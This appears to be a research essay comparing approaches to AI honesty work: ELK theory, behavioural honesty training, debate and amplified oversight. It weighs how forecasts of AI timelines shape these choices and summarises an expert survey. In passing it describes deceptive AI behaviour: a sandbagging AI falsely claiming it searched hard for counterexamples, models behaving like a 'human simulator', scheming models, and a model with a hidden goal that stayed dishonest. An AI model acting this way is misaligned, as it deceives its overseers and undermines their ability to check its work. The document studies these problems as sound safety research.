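A commenter on an earlier post by Clymer, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, gave this example. Suppose that in 2020 a foundation believed AGI would arrive around 2050, mostly because everyone around it did. If it trained an AI only on its own writings and asked whether the forecast was well founded, it is hard to see why the AI would say no.

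Clymer's answer is to grade an AI on its reasoning, not on whether graders agree with its conclusions. Graders could ask about subjects they have no strong opinions on, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and reward the AI for noticing important uncertainties and responding sensibly to evidence. He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who can guide a stone to a place they couldn't put it by hand. To see whether the training works, developers could hide everything written after 2020 from the AI and test whether it rediscovers the main results since then.

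Developers could run such a test on ELK by training a model on text from before December 2021, giving it the story of the vault, and seeing whether it comes up with the human simulator. If it failed, Fiona would have little reason to trust it with harder parts of the problem. If it succeeded, she would know that it can find flaws that people found, but not whether it can find the ones they missed.

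Bowkis and colleagues explain why practice on easier tasks may not be enough. Suppose developers want an AI to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They can't score its designs directly, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure something other than honesty, the AI learns to predict that instead.

Unfinished theory could make this problem worse. Charbel-Raphaël warned that if current theory is badly mistaken, giving it to future AI could entrench the mistake. The automated researchers tend to follow the existing literature. When they worked on flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one published idea. They abandoned the usual approach to two other faults when something else scored higher, but an AI working on belief would have no score to help it decide when to change direction. People who prepare an agenda could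 reduce the risk by including which approaches failed and why, and which assumptions they are least sure of.

### Would capabilities research speed up first?

Even if AI could do good theory, it might arrive too late. Carlsmith is most worried about scenarios in which AI rapidly speeds up capabilities work while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labor. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect capabilities work to speed up first. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, so AI can try something, see the score and try again.

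Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times faster from the start of 2028, and research on belief ten times faster from the start of 2029. During 2028, capabilities research would make ten years of progress at the old pace, while research on belief would make one. The two fields would then move at the same speed, so research on belief would stay nine years further behind. A three-month delay would leave it a little over two years further behind. It could catch up only if AI helped it more than it helped capabilities research.

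AI systems might do the foundational work themselves if computing power becomes the main limit on capabilities research. Companies need huge numbers of chips to test new ways of training large models, but an AI theorist needs only enough to run. Wentworth doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research at all. A company with more AI researchers than it could supply with experiments might then set some of them to work on belief without much effect on its other plans. Its leaders would still have to want the results, which is why Jurkovic's advice about credibility matters most to people who expect a fast takeoff.

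Preparation helps here too. If vague problems delay the use of AI on theory, stating them precisely now will shorten the delay. With the made-up numbers, each month saved is worth nine months of progress at the old pace.

### Trusting an AI's work on honesty

Carlsmith says people can decide whether to believe a piece of research by judging the work itself or by judging the process that produced it, including the AI. With a Lean proof, they only need to judge the work. But he doubts that people hired online for small tasks could judge new string theory research, even with AI assistance. Experts reading an AI's theory of belief could be in a similar position. They would then have to judge the AI instead, including whether it reports what it really thinks.

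The plan to have AI systems do the foundational work is circular. Suppose Fiona asks an AI to solve ELK, and it gives her a training method with a 300-page argument that the method works. The method passes every test she and George can devise. She then asks the AI whether it knows of any case where the method fails. If the AI behaves like the human simulator, it will say no, because she has found no such case. Her question about the method is as hard to check as her original question about the diamond, so she would need an honest AI to get a reliable answer.

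Clymer thinks people can escape this circle without solving ELK. He expects AI systems as competent as humans to be enough if they "vaguely try to be helpful" and keep doing so as their research gets harder, and he questions the value of much past work on extracting knowledge from superhuman AI. He concedes that his plan fails if the AI is badly misaligned from the start, for example if it only wants human approval. One commenter objected that most AI systems will fall somewhere between earnest and scheming, with goals that shift with their surroundings, and that a group of them correcting one another could drift in any direction. If Clymer is right, theoretical work delegated to AI becomes easier to trust but also less necessary.

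People could also delegate some parts of the theory to an AI they don't trust. In ARC's game, the breaker looks for a case in which a proposed method would fail. If an AI finds one, Fiona's team can often check it itself, whatever the AI's motives. The same goes for an AI that plays the builder, because others can attack its proposals. Trust becomes essential when the breaker reports that it looked hard and found nothing, because a sandbagging AI would report the same. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses this sort of partial deference, in which people fully trust AI on some tasks and keep control of others.

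To reach that point safely, Fiona would need a roughly human-level AI that admits when it hasn't tried hard and mentions its doubts, but not a complete solution to ELK. Behavioural methods aim to produce such an AI. If they worked, the AI could help develop the theory that people will need for systems they can't check at all, so behavioural honesty methods may be a precondition for delegating the theory. This gives someone who expects short timelines and accepts Nesov's argument a reason to support behavioural work alongside the theory they hope to hand over.

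AI systems aren't yet honest enough for us to rely on their judgment of a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The best honesty training in Anthropic's 2025 study still left about a third of answers dishonest. A model like that might still be useful for finding counterexamples to proposed solutions.

Behavioural methods in turn depend on some theory. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that some alignment experiments probably don't measure what they are meant to measure, because of an assumption nobody noticed, and that finding such errors is conceptual work. Cooney and colleagues found such an error when they saw little evidence that most of the models trained to hide things were lying. An AI that optimised a lie detector on those models would have improved its score without necessarily getting better at detecting lies.

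## Do timelines explain why researchers rank honesty work differently?

If timelines explained the different rankings, researchers who expect powerful AI soon would favour behavioural honesty methods, and those who expect it later would favour foundational work on belief. We can check this only roughly, because people who write about honesty research often don't say when they expect powerful AI.

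### Who favours what

The table lists the positions of some of the main organisations and individuals. Where a cell is blank, the organisation or person may have stated a view elsewhere.

| Who and when | Timeline | Takeoff | Honesty work favoured, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, ARC, December 2021 | | Want to be ready for a fast one | A worst-case solution to ELK, because it would hold however training shapes a model |
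| MIRI, 2021, as Cotra described it | | | AI that thinks more like people, because a worst-case solution to ELK seems unlikely |
| Hilton, then at OpenAI, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, January 2022 | Finds 10 to 40 years to transformative AI plausible | Finds a slow one plausible | Truthful language models, as practice for aligning AGI |
| Clymer, 2025 | | | Little need to extract knowledge from superhuman AI, because helpful human-level AI could take over the research |
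| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Find powerful AI by 2030 plausible | Find runaway acceleration plausible, but expect no sudden jumps | Debate and other AI-assisted oversight, because companies could add it to current training quickly |
| Wang and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025 | | | Fine-tuning on honest replies, because it did best in their tests |
| OpenAI researchers, late 2025 | | | Confessions, because a model can admit to cheating without losing its reward |
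| Cooney and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | | | Better tests of lie detectors, because current detectors can't support strong claims |
| Christiano, ARC, 2026 | | Expects much faster progress within a year or two | Theory at ARC, in case existing methods fail, but mostly scientific understanding for the field |

The rows for Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute are each based on one research project, not on the organisation's own ranking. Large organisations also pursue several plans at once. Shah and colleagues describe OpenAI as focusing on automating alignment research, citing a 2022 plan. Google DeepMind agrees that companies should automate this research when they can, but treats automation as a way to speed up the work, not as the main aim.

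### Comparing the cases

Only Hilton and Google DeepMind have an entry in every column, and together they are evidence against the idea that timelines explain the different rankings. Hilton was considering a period from about 2032 to 2062 and Google DeepMind was preparing for powerful AI by 2030, but both chose practical work on the kind of model that companies already train.

They do both assume that developers will build powerful AI with something like today's techniques and that its abilities will grow without sudden jumps. If both assumptions hold, researchers can test a method on each new model and fix whatever breaks, whether they have 5 years or 25. The reader of Hilton's essay who at first doubted that takeoff speed mattered could easily see why the work would lose much of its value if AGI came from something unlike modern deep learning.

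Researchers with similar timelines can also choose different work. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, at least as soon as anything Google DeepMind assumed, yet he returned to ARC to work on theory. The two statements are more than a year apart and refer to different milestones, so the comparison is rough. But if short timelines alone determined which work researchers chose, Christiano would have chosen behavioural methods.

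Christiano works on fundamentally new methods but thinks only a little of the field's effort should go into them. Timelines can't explain this difference, because he holds both judgements with the same forecast. Shah and colleagues similarly consider quick, practical methods the right focus for a leading AI developer's main safety plan, but also endorse slower bets, including agent foundations (the theory of how rational agents should reason), the science of deep learning, and mathematical proofs about AI systems. In both cases, the ranking depends on who will do the work and how much of it others are already doing.

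ARC and MIRI also disagreed in 2021. In Cotra's account, they disagreed about whether a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, which two people could dispute even if they shared the same timelines.

So far, timelines seem to be one of several influences on how researchers rank honesty work. But a handful of cases is too few to establish a correlation, and the researchers who publish their reasons may not be typical.

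### What Google DeepMind's assumptions imply

The best evidence that timelines matter comes from Google DeepMind, because Shah and colleagues list their assumptions and what they think follows from each. We can therefore check which assumptions determine their approach to honesty.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" assumes that nothing in the current approach to AI will stop it at human level, and concludes that people will need AI's help to supervise AI, which it calls "amplified oversight". The goal is for a person to judge an AI's answer as well as they would if they understood all the AI's reasons for giving it. Suppose an AI writes a contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer can't check all of it, but a second AI could point to a flaw in a few lines, which the lawyer could judge quickly. Debate works on the same principle. People would need this kind of help whether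 powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2050.

Shah and colleagues give the forecast as their reason for wanting methods that are ready at short notice. Their assumption that AI won't improve in sudden jumps matters as much, because it allows them to prepare for the next few generations of models and leave stronger ones until later. Their methods therefore don't have to withstand arbitrarily capable AI. ARC's standard was much stricter, because it rejected any proposal that failed in even one plausible case.

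Shah and colleagues also have a reason unrelated to timelines for not relying on ELK-style methods. They discuss attempts to get honest answers without improving human supervision, such as contrast-consistent search. Suppose Fiona's developers give the vault's predictor many pairs of statements, such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault", without saying which is true. They train a probe to give the two statements in each pair probabilities that add up to one. A model's beliefs should be consistent in this way, so the developers hope the probe will find them.

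But Fiona's opinions are consistent too, so a probe that tracked what she would believe could also pass the test, and it would be wrong whenever a thief fooled her. Shah and colleagues cite a proof that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency test, and experiments in which the probes picked up whatever distinction stood out most in the data. They expect progress on methods like this to come mainly from experiments unless there is a dramatic advance in theory.

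They have more confidence in amplified oversight because they think both theory and experiments support it. But the experiments they review are less encouraging than this suggests. Two early studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. In a later study, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In another, debate did not significantly beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information the judge lacked. Training AI models to debate improved accuracy by about 4% in one test.

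If Shah and colleagues became convinced that powerful AI would not arrive before 2045, they would have less reason to insist on methods that are ready at short notice, and might move some effort to the slower bets they already endorse. They would still need AI's help with supervision and still doubt that anyone knows how to make a probe find the right beliefs. Their timeline therefore seems to affect how they divide their effort more than it affects their opinion of ELK.

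Even the part that the forecast seems to explain may have another cause. Google DeepMind trains large models, so it would probably favour methods that fit its training process whatever it believed about 2030.

### How much of the danger comes from power-seeking AI?

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton offers two explanations of why people disagree about research like his. One is that they differ in how much weight they give to particular dangers, especially power-seeking AI.

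He distinguishes two ways of choosing a project. In a "method-driven" project, researchers pick a task because it tests a method. Redwood Research, for example, trained a model to continue stories without describing injuries because this was a convenient way to learn how to make failures extremely rare. In an "output-driven" project, researchers pick a goal worth reaching, such as a truthful assistant, and use whatever methods get them there.

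Researchers who think most of the danger comes from power-seeking AI will want to test methods for preventing it. Those who also worry about other dangers, as Hilton does, have more reason to build a truthful assistant, because the practice might help with dangers that nobody has clearly described yet.

Timelines explain some differences between researchers who all study current models. They don't explain as well why others prefer theory, since people can study power-seeking AI with experiments or with mathematics. They also don't predict individual cases well. The reader who expected a fast takeoff thought that power-seeking AI would probably cause an existential catastrophe. He also gave more than a 20% chance that AI persuasion would first destroy people's ability to prevent it. A person with those beliefs could value truthful models because he fears power-seeking AI.

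Hilton's distinction also complicates the usual link between behavioural work and short timelines. He thought method-driven projects were plausibly the most valuable experimental work at the time and called the output-driven approach a "longer-term play". His own programme was behavioural, but he didn't present it as the choice for people who expect short timelines.

### How hard is the problem?

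Hilton's other explanation is that people disagree about how sophisticated the methods for aligning AGI will need to be, which affects how much theory is worth.

To see how this interacts with timelines, suppose an extra behavioural team would add 10 percentage points to the chance of getting an honest AI, but only if simple methods can work at all. An extra theory team would help only if simple methods can't work, in which case it would have a 3% chance of finding an alternative in time if timelines are short and a 10% chance if they are long. Hannah, Ivan and Jamal agree on these made-up figures but disagree about how likely simple methods are to work. The table shows how many percentage points each of them would expect each team to add.

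| | Chance that simple methods can work | Behavioural team | Theory team, short timelines | Theory team, long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | 80% | 8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Ivan | 40% | 4 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Jamal | 10% | 1 | 2.7 | 9 |

Hannah prefers the behavioural team on either timeline, and Jamal prefers the theory team on either. Only Ivan's choice depends on the timeline. Hannah would prefer theory only if the theorists had more than a 40% chance of success, and Jamal would prefer behavioural work only if they had less than about a 1% chance. So Hannah and Jamal could argue about timelines without changing their choice of project, because they disagree about whether simple methods will work.

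Christiano's estimates have the same structure. Multiplying his 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will fail by his 10% chance that ARC will succeed gives 2% to 3%, roughly the couple of percent by which he thinks ARC might reduce the risk of takeover. He and Hannah roughly agree on how likely simple methods are to work. That view fits his advice to the field but not his own job, which he can still reasonably do if few other people can.

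The table leaves out another use of testing simple methods. Hilton points out that if they solve part of the problem, testing shows which parts remain. A truthful model would also let researchers study how well honesty carries over to new situations. Ivan could therefore back the behavioural team for a year to find out whether his view should be closer to Hannah's or Jamal's.

Hilton later moved from OpenAI to ARC, from a practical programme to a theoretical one. We can't infer from the move alone which of his beliefs changed, if any. He was already drawn to both kinds of work in 2022, so he could have moved without changing his timelines.

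### Will today's methods carry over?

People who agree that simple methods might work can also disagree about whether tests on current models would show that they do. The commenter on *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* who warned that honesty training might fail on unfamiliar questions thought those questions contained the whole alignment problem.

Hilton replied that his plan included adversarial training, in which researchers look for tasks that make the model say false things and then train it to do better on them. The commenter didn't count this as alignment research, because it only adds the hard cases to the training data, which ordinary machine-learning research would do anyway. They wanted Hilton to invent artificial problems that require other kinds of generalisation.

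Neither Hilton nor the commenter mentioned a date in this exchange. They disagreed about what an experiment on today's models can show. A new forecast wouldn't obviously change either person's mind, but new experiments could. Hilton could cite the honesty that carried over to new subjects in Anthropic's 2025 study of dishonest models, and the commenter could cite the model with a hidden goal in the same study, which stayed mostly dishonest.

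Some probes work well when people supply correct labels for training, but Shah and colleagues also caution that nobody knows how well such probes will do on questions too hard for people to answer.

### Skills and resources

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in researchers' skills rather than in their views about AI. Hilton recommended a mixture of approaches partly because output-driven projects could make better use of people who "thrive on practical problems". An excellent engineer and an excellent mathematician could agree with every estimate in the table above and still choose different projects, because their skills would be more useful on different ones.

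Resources also affect how researchers rank honesty work. Google DeepMind can test a training method on models that outsiders can't train, while ARC's theorists can make progress with imaginary predictors and small networks. Forethought gives funders and researchers separate advice for the same reason.

Researchers may also adjust their beliefs to fit their skills, so that a theorist comes to find long timelines or hard alignment more convincing. If so, their timelines would correlate with their rankings even if timelines had no influence on how they ranked the work.

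### A survey of experts

In *Expert Survey*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to score 105 areas of technical research. They invited 515, many of whom had written important papers in those areas, and 53 scored at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of the 53 worked in universities, and most of the others in companies or non-profits.

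Respondents chose the fields they knew and scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score was how far they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The tractability score was how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the 76 areas that had enough answers.

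None of the areas was called "honesty", but several overlap with it.

| Area | Rank of 76 | Importance | Tractability | People scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Detecting hidden abilities, including sandbagging | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
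| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 7 or 8 |

Much of the gap between ELK and the top of the list comes from the tractability question, which gave every area the same two years, so the preference for practical work is less clear than it looks at first. On importance alone, ELK would tie for 19th. If a longer period had raised its tractability score by one point, with nothing else changed, it would have tied for ninth overall. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition puts slow research at a disadvantage, and they list ELK among the important areas that probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

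Respondents also mostly scored ELK by their own standards. ELK was listed under interpretability and the tests for deception under a different heading, so respondents saw both only if they chose both fields. Nobody had to say which of the two they would fund. The eight people who scored ELK and the four who scored the tests for deception might not overlap at all.

O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents about their field, job, experience and employer, but not when they expected powerful AI, so the survey can't show whether people with short timelines gave ELK lower scores. It does contain indirect evidence, because everyone answered the tractability question about the same two years and $10 million. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive shouldn't affect those answers much, unless respondents expected AI to speed up the research within that time.

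They still disagreed a great deal about some theoretical areas. Twelve people scored the tractability of designing AI systems whose safety can be verified, and their scores typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. For detecting hidden abilities, the typical difference was about 0.4 points.

Interpretability foundations is especially relevant because it covers how models represent concepts and where those concepts fail to match human ones, which is close to the problem ARC calls ontology identification. Importance scores for this area typically differed from the average by about 1.6 points. The question asked respondents to suppose that researchers had solved the area's core problems, so doubts about whether they would finish in time should have had little effect on the scores. Only eight people scored the area, so one or two strong opinions could account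 for much of the spread.
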